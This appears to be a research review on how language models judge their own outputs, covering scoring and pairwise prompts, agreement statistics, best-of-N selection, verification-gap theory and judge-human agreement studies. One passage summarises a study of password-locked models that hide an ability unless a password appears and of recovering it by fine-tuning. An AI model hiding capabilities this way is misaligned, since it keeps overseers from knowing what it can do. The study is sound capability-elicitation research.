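# Self-Evaluation by Language Models: What Prompting Achieves and Whether Fine-Tuning Improves the Choice of Outputs

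## How a model evaluates its own outputs and how its judgment is tested

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling routine draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the routine always picks the most likely token, and at one, it draws in proportion to the model's probabilities. When the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different outputs, so sampling several and keeping the best can give a better answer, provided there is a way to identify the best one. In self-evaluation, the model judges its own outputs. Using those judgments to choose one of several outputs is called self-selection.

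Researchers first chose among a model's outputs by training another model to judge them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and used about 65,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any summary a numerical score. They could then sample many summaries of a post, in some runs as many as 512, and keep the one with the highest score. Training looked necessary at the time. The obvious alternative was to rank summaries by the probability that an ordinary language model assigned to them, and on pairs written by their best models this ranking agreed with people half the time or less, against 62% for the reward model. Larger models later became good at following written instructions, so researchers could prompt them to judge outputs. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022),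 in *Constitutional AI*, gave language models 438 pairs of assistant responses as multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with those of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The prompted models did not quite match the reward models, but they improved with size, and the large ones improved further when they reasoned in writing before answering. Bai and colleagues expected models above 52 billion parameters to be competitive. Whether prompting can replace this training has remained an open question.

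### Ways of asking for a judgment

The simplest method is to show the judge the prompt and one output and ask for a score, say from 0 to 100. This takes one call per output, and the scores can rank any number of outputs. But the scores are coarse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 score answers on a 0–100 scale, and the model used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same prompt got identical scores about two-thirds of the time, so a selector could not use the scores to choose between them.

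Asking the judge which of two outputs is better avoids most ties. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints a well-known prompt for such comparisons. It tells the judge to be impartial, lists qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. It also warns the judge not to favour an answer for its length or position. The warning about position is there because swapping the two answers can flip the verdict. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran every comparison in both orders with five recent models, and the two verdicts matched in 78% to 89% of cases. They counted contradictory verdicts as ties, which is a common remedy.

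Pairwise comparison also takes much more compute as outputs are added, since four outputs make six pairs and sixteen make 120. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) avoided this by listing all four sampled answers in a single multiple-choice question and using the probability the model gave each answer's letter, averaged over shuffled orders. They also tried adding "None of the above", because a model that has to choose among four wrong answers will otherwise pick one with apparent confidence.

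For questions with a correct answer, the judge can give a yes/no verdict. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) presents the question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the proposed answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The experimenter reads the probability that the model assigns to each option as its next token. The score, called P(True), is the probability of "True" divided by the total for both options. If the model puts 0.6 on "True" and 0.2 on "False", with the rest on irrelevant tokens, P(True) is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This score is much finer than a written number, but it requires access to token probabilities, which commercial providers do not always grant. Ren and colleagues had to leave out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for that reason.

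A critique states in words what is wrong with an output. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a model had recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. When asked what was harmful about its response, the model wrote that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When then asked to rewrite the response, it warned against doing so. Unlike a score alone, a critique can guide a revision. But critiques do not rank outputs, so using them to select one requires a further step.

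### What fine-tuning changes

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and on the text it receives. Prompting changes only the text, so its effect ends when the prompt is removed. A judging prompt can be several pages long, with a rubric (a written list of criteria) and worked examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on new examples. For a judge, these are outputs paired with human ratings, right-or-wrong labels, or another model's verdicts. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that already wrote summaries, added one new layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give a higher number to the summary people preferred.

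The contrast is not sharp, because a prompted judge has usually already been trained on human judgments. Lambert describes the usual stages of building an assistant as training on instructions and good responses, then training on human preferences between responses, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A chat model that judges from a prompt alone has therefore already learned a good deal about human preferences, but it has not been trained for the task of judging.

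Changing a model's weights and adding human judgments are separate steps. Putting five human-rated examples in a prompt adds human judgments without changing the weights. Fine-tuning on another model's verdicts changes the weights but adds no new human judgments. An experiment that compares a plain prompt with a judge trained on human ratings changes both at once, so a gain could come from either.

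### Which model does the judging

People use "self-evaluation" for several arrangements, and it is not safe to carry a result from one to another.

In Bai and colleagues' critiques, the request for criticism comes right after the response, in the same conversation. The model therefore reads everything that led up to the response, including the reasoning behind any mistakes.

For P(True), the same model instead receives a fresh prompt containing only the question and the proposed answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* notes that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell whether a text is its own. Models still had trouble judging their own samples, and models of every size were better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. One explanation the paper offers is that a model's samples tend to lie near its own boundary between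 valid and invalid answers; another is overconfidence. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) for a typical sample was close to 50%. Showing the model five of its samples before asking about one of them helped on short-answer questions, but helped less on questions that need long answers, such as programming problems.

A third possibility is to train a copy of the writer as the judge. Stiennon and colleagues did this by training both the judge (a reward model) and the final writer from the same summarising model. The judge and writer then share most of their knowledge but have different weights.

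Finally, the judge can be a separate model. Most of the published evidence on judging concerns this case. A separate judge may know more or less than the writer, and it avoids self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve. Results with separate judges are therefore evidence of how well models judge in general, but only indirect evidence of how well a model judges itself.

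### Measures of agreement

If people have picked the better output in each of 100 pairs and a judge picks the same one in 67, the judge's pairwise accuracy is 67%. Flipping a coin would get 50%, so this judge is about a third of the way from chance to perfect accuracy. The result also depends on how ties are counted. Landesberg found that GPT-5's scores favored the correct output in 67.6% of the pairs where both the scores and the reference labels differed, but the figure fell to 55.2% when the judge's ties were counted as coin flips.

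Correlation suits ratings on a scale and runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation). Suppose people rate four outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the judge gives them 3, 5, 4 and 8. The ordinary correlation, written *r*, is 0.84. It would stay at 0.84 if the judge added two points to every score, so a judge can be far too generous and still have a high correlation. Rank correlations use only the order of the outputs. The judge here puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Spearman's version, which correlates the ranks, is 0.80.

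When the judgments are categories, some agreement comes for free. Imagine a person and a judge who each accept 80 of 100 answers as correct and who give the same verdict on 80 of them. If both had handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of answers anyway. Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

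If half the answers were right and half wrong, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. The choice of measure can change which judges pass. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges in two ways. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but nine of those failed the second test, which compared their kappa with the kappa between human raters.

A model's agreement with human raters is best compared with how often raters agree with each other, because people disagree too. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed 72% of the time, equivalent to 36 out of 50 pairs. The rate depends heavily on which summaries are paired. When both were high-temperature samples from a single model, even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%, so much of the disagreement was probably due to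 carelessness or different readings of the task rather than settled differences in taste. Agreeing on the best of several summaries is harder still. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an author and a hired labeler chose the same best summary out of four 38% of the time, where chance is 25%.

Noisy human labels also limit the score any judge can get. As a rough calculation, suppose each rater independently picks the truly better output with the same probability on every pair. If two raters agree on 65% of pairs, each is right about 77% of the time, so a flawless judge would score about 77% against one rater's labels.

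### Best-of-N and its benchmarks

Best-of-N is the standard way to turn judgments into a choice. It samples N outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The result's quality depends on the samples as well as the judge, so a fair test compares it with a random pick as the floor and oracle selection as the ceiling. Oracle selection is the pick a perfect judge would make from the same samples.

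Landesberg illustrates this with four answers to one prompt, of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Oracle selection gets 0.90, while a random pick averages 0.74, as does a judge that gives all four the same score. Landesberg defines a judge's recovery as the fraction of the gap between random and oracle selection that it closes. Selection uses only the judge's top choice, so a judge can order most pairs correctly and still choose badly. If it swaps the top two answers but otherwise orders them perfectly, it gets five of the six pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 83%, but its pick has a quality of 0.70, below the random average.

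For questions with a right answer, the oracle succeeds whenever at least one sample is right. If each sample independently has a 30% chance of being right, a random pick succeeds 30% of the time, while an oracle choosing from four samples succeeds 76% of the time. The oracle's success rate keeps rising with more samples, but a judge's may not. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) plotted the quality of judges' picks against the oracle's for up to 32 samples. They note that a larger pool is more likely to contain both a correct answer and a wrong one that the judge overrates.

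Majority vote selects the most common answer among several samples, without using a judge. If five samples end in 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, the answer is 12. The method works only where answers can match exactly, which rules out essays and summaries, and it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong. Self-selection on maths and factual questions should still be compared with majority vote, because the judging adds nothing if it can't beat a simple count.

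### Ranking systems and choosing answers

Many claims that models judge about as well as people rest on rankings of whole systems, where a system is a model that has answered many prompts. These rankings can be correct even when the judge is often wrong about individual answers, because its errors average out. Suppose system A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, and the judge is right 67% of the time with no bias towards either system. The judge will then favour A on 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 53% of prompts, which over a few thousand prompts is enough to rank A first almost every time. Errors don't average out this way when a model selects among its own outputs, because each choice concerns one prompt, so a wrong judgment directly affects the output chosen. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that on mathematical tasks, judges consistently picked out the better model, but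 their verdicts on individual answers, though often above 80% accurate, were still wrong too often to rely on.

Frick and colleagues measured this drop within a single judge. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 20 models almost exactly as the voters did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97, and it matched individual votes 67% of the time. They also gave it pairs of answers that one model had written to the same prompt, one correct and one incorrect, which is close to the task in self-selection. It chose the correct answer 86% of the time on competition mathematics, 63% on graduate-level science and 54% on programming. Newer models would surely score higher on these questions, but there is still a gap between ranking models and judging single answers. In Han and Kim's test on 4,000 Arena votes,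 Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put only two of 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order (a tau of 0.89), but its kappa on single verdicts was just 0.30. Part of that low kappa must be noise, since each comparison had only one user's vote. Some judges also rank systems poorly, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did with a tau of 0.17.

Correlation over a whole dataset can mislead in a similar way. Suppose people rate the two answers to an easy prompt 8 and 9, and the two answers to a hard prompt 2 and 3. A judge scores the first pair 9 and 8 and the second pair 3 and 2. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings because both are higher for the easy prompt, but it picks the worse answer to each prompt.

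Landesberg measured how much this matters on 5,000 Arena prompts with four answers each. About 81% of the variation in the reference scores lay between prompts, which doesn't help a selector choose among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 within prompts. Its picks recovered 21% of the available gain, and it found the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. A small pilot was closer to self-selection because all four answers came from one model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, though the judge was GPT-4.1-mini. The overall correlation was higher, at 0.70, but the judge's picks recovered only 2% of the available gain. That 2% could easily be far off, because the pilot had only 24 prompts and its reference labels came from GPT-5.2 rather than people.

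These results do not establish a limit on what judges can do. When Landesberg tested five judges on the same 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69% of the gain. Llama 3.3 70B recovered the least, 19%. It had written three of the four answers to each prompt, which may explain the result, but it may also have been the weakest of the five models. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

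## What theory says about choosing among one's own outputs

The arithmetic is simplest for questions with a correct answer. A model answers the same question many times, and a verifier accepts the answers it judges correct and rejects the rest. The selector then submits one of the accepted answers at random. In self-selection, the verifier is the same model with a different prompt. How often the submitted answer is right depends on three numbers: the chance p that a single sample is correct, the rate t at which the verifier accepts correct answers, and the rate f at which it accepts wrong ones.

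Of all the samples, a share pt are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. With enough samples, the submitted answer is therefore right with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, 24 correct answers and 14 wrong ones pass, so an answer picked at random from those that pass is correct 24/38 = 63% of the time. If the model instead accepts 60% of its own wrong answers, 42 of them pass alongside the same 24 correct ones, and accuracy falls to 24/66 = 36%, hardly better than the 30% from submitting a random sample.

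Drawing more samples doesn't fix this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that with N samples the success rate is the fraction above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f. The multiplier is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. If it accepts none, the selector gives no answer, which counts as a failure. The stricter verifier in the example reaches 54% with four samples and is within a point of its limit with ten. The lenient one reaches 36% with four samples and stays there. Oracle selection would reach 97% with ten.

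The formula is easier to read as odds. Before selection, the odds of a correct answer are 3 to 7. The verifier multiplies them by t/f, which gives 12 to 7 in the first case and 4 to 7 in the second. The limit therefore depends on the verifier only through the ratio of its two acceptance rates. A strict verifier that accepts 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has the same 63% limit as the first, though it needs more samples to reach it. If t and f are equal, selection doesn't improve accuracy, and if f is larger, selection reduces it. A verifier's overall accuracy can be misleading, because when a model is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but doesn't improve selection.

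### Where the assumptions matter

The formula holds for one question at a time, with samples drawn independently, so applying it to an average over many questions can mislead. If the model gets one question right 60% of the time and another never, the average is 30%, as before, but the stricter verifier's limits are 86% and 0%, which average to 43% rather than 63%. Real questions vary this much in difficulty. According to Iyengar, Meta's Llama 3 8B solves competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

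Judging each answer several times and taking the majority verdict can lower accuracy when the verifier is noisy. If the lenient verifier has a 60% chance of accepting any wrong answer on each viewing, the majority of many verdicts will accept nearly everything, and accuracy falls from 36% back to 30%. If that chance were 20%, the same procedure would reject nearly all the wrong answers. Iyengar shows that extra verdicts lower the limit exactly when they raise false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on a set of 500 competition problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on graduate-level science questions.

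Best-of-N usually picks the answer with the highest score, so with many samples the result depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are correct, rather than on the average accuracy of acceptable answers. Extra samples can therefore reduce accuracy. Suppose a judge scores the correct answer 7 and most wrong answers lower, but gives a 9 to one attractive mistake that the model makes 5% of the time. With p still at 30%, the selected answer is correct 66% of the time with six samples, because the mistake usually doesn't appear among them. With fifty samples, the mistake almost always appears, and accuracy drops to 8%.

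The best number of samples is smaller still when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports a calculation, based on programming problems, in which the best number was three or fewer. When a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best number was zero for almost every model.

### The generation-verification gap

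Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the gain from judging into a general measure. They start from a model's samples, use a verifier's scores to reweight them (in most of their experiments, by discarding samples below a cut-off), and compare average quality before and after:

gap = J(samples after reweighting) − J(all samples),

where J is average quality, or on maths questions the share of correct answers. When the same model writes and judges, this generation-verification gap is what the model gains by filtering its own samples with its own judgment. In the example above, it is 33 percentage points for the stricter verifier and 6 for the lenient one. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. With 70 points of room, the two verifiers have relative gaps of 47% and 9%.

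They measured both gaps in open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once, with four worked examples in the prompt. The researchers compared four ways of judging. Multiple choice uses the probability of "Correct" against "Incorrect", much like P(True). Two other methods ask for a short justification, followed by either a score from 1 to 10 or a yes/no verdict. The last is a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, some of the gaps were as follows, in percentage points:

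| Model | Accuracy before judging (%) | Multiple choice | Score 1–10 | Yes/no | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 71.7 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | −0.4 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 61.0 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |

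The gains were small, never more than eight points. Multiple choice and tournaments produced the largest gains but also the losses, while judging after a written justification produced smaller, steadier gains. Results also depended on the filter's cut-off. With multiple choice, Qwen-2 0.5B gained about three points when the filter kept its highest-scoring answers to each question, but lost almost seven when the filter applied one fixed cut-off to every question. That gain is some evidence against Song and colleagues' conclusion that small models cannot self-improve, though the results for Qwen-1.5 0.5B fit it well.

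Their best-known result is that the relative gap grows with the computing power used in pretraining, at least when the model gives scores from 1 to 10. In the Qwen-1.5 family, it rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion, with a dip at 7 billion. The absolute gap showed no such trend. It was 2.1 points for the 4-billion model and 2.5 for the 72-billion one, because larger models removed a larger share of their errors but had fewer to remove. The relative gap also didn't grow consistently in two of the three families of assistant-trained models, and the exception, Llama-2-Chat, had only three sizes. This seriously limits the result, since nearly everyone uses assistant models.

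Varying one model at a time, Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the size of the verifier but shrank with the size of the writer, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. In self-evaluation the same model does both jobs, so both change together, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect will be larger.

The task matters at least as much as the model. On 4×4 sudokus, most models gained nothing or lost a little, even though checking a completed sudoku is far easier than solving one. Qwen-2 72B was an exception, going from 9% correct to 26%. Song and colleagues suspect the reason is that base models' training data contains plenty of checked maths but few checked sudokus. On factual questions from Natural Questions, the gain was below one point for every model and often negative. Their explanation is that recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge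 as producing it.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives reason to doubt this explanation. The researchers trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and later training on other facts harmed recognition less than production. The gap closed once they had seen a fact often enough. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 showed the same pattern on real basketball scores from 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. The selection formula gives 87% for those rates. That is probably too optimistic for self-selection, because the researchers made the false scores by altering the true ones, whereas a model's own wrong answers were plausible enough for it to write.

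Newer models also complicate the link between scale and self-improvement. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, measuring the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. This difference, which is the selection formula minus p, predicted the actual gains from resampling better as the number of attempts rose from three to ten. Models gained least when they checked their own work. Better solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, so in the formula, f rose with p. Training for reasoning made this worse in both Qwen families where the researchers could compare models before and after that training.

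Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models they tested gained little from a separate check because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain from checking their own work. The explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from phrase counts whether the checking caused the difference in gains. A model that has already removed the errors it can detect would leave mostly errors it can't, and that alone would raise f.

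### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve by filtering its own outputs, even though it receives no new information, because some of what it has learned is hard to reach by ordinary sampling. They call the process of reaching it "sharpening", which means moving probability onto the outputs that the model already rates highly.

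Their theory uses the simplest possible rating, the probability that the model assigns to a whole response. This is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the response with the highest probability can be very hard. Suppose the first word of an answer is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The most likely continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Always choosing the most likely next word leads to an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although an answer beginning with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Sampling several complete answers and keeping the most probable would usually find the answer beginning with B.

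The model must have some chance of writing the top-rated response. If that chance is one in a thousand, it takes a thousand samples on average to see the response once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of queries that grows with this average. Sharpening can happen at the time of use, through best-of-N, or through training on the selected responses, after which a single sample is enough.

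In the experiments, keeping the most probable of up to 50 samples beat picking one at random for every combination of model and task. It did not always beat taking the most likely next word at each step, but every model gained on at least one task. Drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse. For Llama 3.2 3B, probability predicted correctness poorly. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school maths, selecting by probability favoured short responses, which are more probable but leave less room for working through the problem.

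These theoretical results depend on the ratings tracking quality. The probability a model assigns to a whole response tracks quality fairly well for maths, but it did no better than chance on summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' best models. Huang and colleagues note that a score from a prompted judge could replace probability in their framework, but they did not test one. The 2025 paper *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* relies even more on the link between ratings and quality, because it measures a model's ability both to solve and to judge by how uncertain its responses are.

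If the ratings favour a wrong answer, sharpening makes the model more confident in that answer. Suppose 40% of a model's samples give the wrong answer 12, 35% give the correct answer 15, and the rest are scattered. Majority vote picks 12. If each round of training triples the odds of the majority answer, its share rises from 40% to 67%, 86% and then 95%, while the correct answer's share falls from 35% to 3%. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that training on majority votes makes the model settle on the majority answer whenever that answer stays the same from round to round. They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only became more confident in its original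 answer.

### Why a prompted judgment may be poor

Sharpening can use only the information already in the model's ratings of its outputs. If the ratings are poor, the case for fine-tuning depends on what is wrong with them.

The model may lack the knowledge it needs to judge its outputs. A judge that has never learned the score of a basketball game can't recognise the right one, however careful the prompt. Better instructions or a rubric should therefore change little, unless the rubric supplies the missing facts, as a reference answer would. A few rated examples would help only with questions that depend on the same facts. Training would have to add new information, so its benefits should keep growing with the amount of data and stay mostly within the subjects covered. Consistent with this account, Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not noticeably improve the overall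 accuracy of frontier models at either recalling or checking facts.

Alternatively, the model may have the knowledge but the prompt doesn't bring it out. In that case, a different prompt should recover much of the loss, for instance by asking for reasoning before the verdict or breaking one broad judgment into several narrow ones. Rubrics and examples should help even when they add no facts. A little training should be enough, and the improvement should carry over to subjects outside the training data. Some evidence supports this explanation. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) improved judgments without training the judge, by using finer scores, repeated evaluations and separate criteria. Song and colleagues found that one model's judgments under different prompts were only weakly correlated. For Qwen-2 1.5B, filtering answers by multiple choice alone gained 5.3 points and by scoring alone 2.8, but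 keeping only answers that passed both gained 7.7, which suggests that neither prompt alone had brought out everything the model could tell about its answers.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested how much training it takes to uncover an ability that a model is known to have. The researchers used models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, then tried to restore it by fine-tuning without the password. Training on 512 examples was not much better than training on four. High-quality examples brought the models close to their full ability on every task except writing critiques of code, which is close to self-evaluation. Even on that task, examples written by the unlocked model worked. However, these abilities had been hidden on purpose, and an ability that a model has never used reliably may take more data to bring out.

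The model may also judge competently by a different standard from the raters'. For example, it may favour a complete summary when they want a short one. Asking for more careful reasoning would then do little, because the model would only apply its own standard more consistently. A rubric should help as far as people can put their standard into words, and rated examples may convey some of the rest. Fine-tuning on the raters' labels should help too, but fine-tuning on another model's verdicts would work only if that model shared the raters' standard. The gains should be smaller with raters who have different tastes. This problem can arise even in maths. Song and colleagues used a yes/no prompt that required the judge to treat a solution as incorrect if it lacked the phrase "The answer is", a rule that a judge could not infer from mathematical knowledge.

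These explanations can all be true of the same judge, and a gain from fine-tuning doesn't show which of them is responsible. Suppose training on 10,000 human-rated answers raises a judge's agreement with people from 67% to 75%. The examples may have taught it facts, made it use facts it already had, or shown it what the raters like. It may also have just learned the expected format. Song and colleagues saw this in models that generate answers. After training on their own filtered answers, two models improved by more than the filtering could explain, because they had learned to put the final answer in the required form.

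Further comparisons are needed to tell the explanations apart. If 50 examples produce nearly the same gain as 10,000, the judge probably didn't need many new facts. If the same 50 examples work as well in the prompt, it didn't need new weights either. Testing the trained judge on other subjects and against other raters would help separate general judging skill from knowledge and taste. Checking whether the model also got better at writing answers is less useful, because that improvement may not reflect new knowledge. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to check its solutions improved its problem-solving, while training it to solve problems did not reliably make it a better checker.

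Prompt experiments are informative mainly when they succeed. If a new prompt that adds no facts or ratings corrects a model's judgment, the model already had what it needed to judge correctly. Repeated failures don't show that the model lacks this, because an untried prompt might still work.

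## Studies that compare prompted ratings with human ratings

Prompted judges became a common substitute for human raters after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. They wrote 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six models, including GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs, with the people casting about 3,000 votes.

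Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which together made up more than a third of the comparisons. With them included, GPT-4 still agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with each other (66% against 63%, where chance is 33%), but both figures are much less impressive. Leaving out ties also makes the differences between judges look smaller. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time and the weaker GPT-3.5 83% of the time when ties were left out. With ties included, the rates were 64% and 54%.

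Many of the comparisons were also easy. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant and won only 2% to 15% of its comparisons, depending on the subject. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models were most evenly matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were most unequal. Samples from a single model are usually closer in quality than answers from different models, so the 70% figure is the better guide to how well a model can choose among its own outputs.

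### Human disagreement as a limit

GPT-4 agreed with people more often (85%) than they agreed with each other (81%), as we should expect of a good judge when raters are noisy. By the earlier rough calculation for noisy labels, when two people agree 81% of the time, a flawless judge would match one person's votes about 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% would mean that it was right about 94% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, and this becomes easier as their votes get noisier.

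In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of machine-written research reports. Two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, while the language model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. By the same calculation, even a flawless judge would have agreed with an individual expert only 70% of the time. The judge may therefore have been excellent, but with only ten pairs, the uncertainty range for its 68% runs from 54%, barely above chance, to 80%.

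For scores on a scale, statisticians describe the noise in the human average by its reliability, the correlation expected between that average and one from a second, similar group of raters. If the reliability is R, no judge can be expected to correlate with the human average above √R. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three frontier models acting as judges rate the behaviour of 25 models on five traits. No judge rated models from its own developer. Human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 on average. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62, so the limit was 0.79, and the correlation was 0.63. For deference, the limit was 0.56 and the correlation was 0.25. Noise in the human ratings explains part of both shortfalls, but the correlation for deference was still less than half its limit.

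A judge's ratings normally correlate more strongly with the mean of several people's ratings than with any one person's, because averaging reduces noise. It is therefore unfair to compare a judge's correlation with the mean to the correlation between two individuals. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) makes this comparison when it reports that a judge's ratings correlated more strongly with the mean of 16 experts' ratings than the experts' ratings did with one another. A judge no better than a typical expert could produce the same result.

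### Agreement among judges

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement among several judges is a sign that their scores are sound, as people often assume. It used 1,182 answers from 27 models to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored each answer. The judges were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two raters.

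| Quality scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. The judges must therefore have shared some scoring tendency that the people did not. On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check, the correlation between judges and people was 88% of the human level, compared with 58% and 66% on the first two.

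Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that judges can be close to people on verifiable criteria but not on subjective ones. But judges agreed with each other more than with people by about the same amount on task quality (0.530 − 0.418 = 0.112) as on hallucinations (0.110). The judges' shared tendency remained on task quality, although they also agreed more with people there. Calling hallucinations subjective is also odd, because whether an answer contains invented facts is a factual question. Task quality may have differed because raters could check it from the answer itself, but one verifiable criterion is too few to tell.

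Adding more judges won't remove a tendency they all share. To measure this, the researchers held out one person and compared both that person's ratings and the judges' ratings with the mean of the other two people's. Converted from the angles they report, the correlations for linguistic acceptability are about 0.25 for a single judge, 0.38 for the average of all five judges and 0.43 for the held-out person. For hallucinations, they are 0.29, 0.41 and 0.44. By extrapolation, the researchers estimate that no number of similar judges would match the person on either quality. The margin on hallucinations is small, but comparing a whole panel with one person favors the judges. On task quality, two judges were enough to beat the person.

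The gap is larger in a second dataset, which covers medical advice in three of the languages. When 14 judges compared pairs of answers, their kappa was 0.445 with each other but 0.128 with people. The dataset doesn't identify who gave each human label, so nobody can measure how well the people agreed with each other, and noisy labels could account for some of the difference.

Contreras's results suggest that LLM judges may share a tendency to rate verbosity mostly by length. The judges' ratings of how verbose a model was had a correlation of 0.87 with its average word count. The correlation for human ratings was 0.44, apparently because people were reacting to padding.

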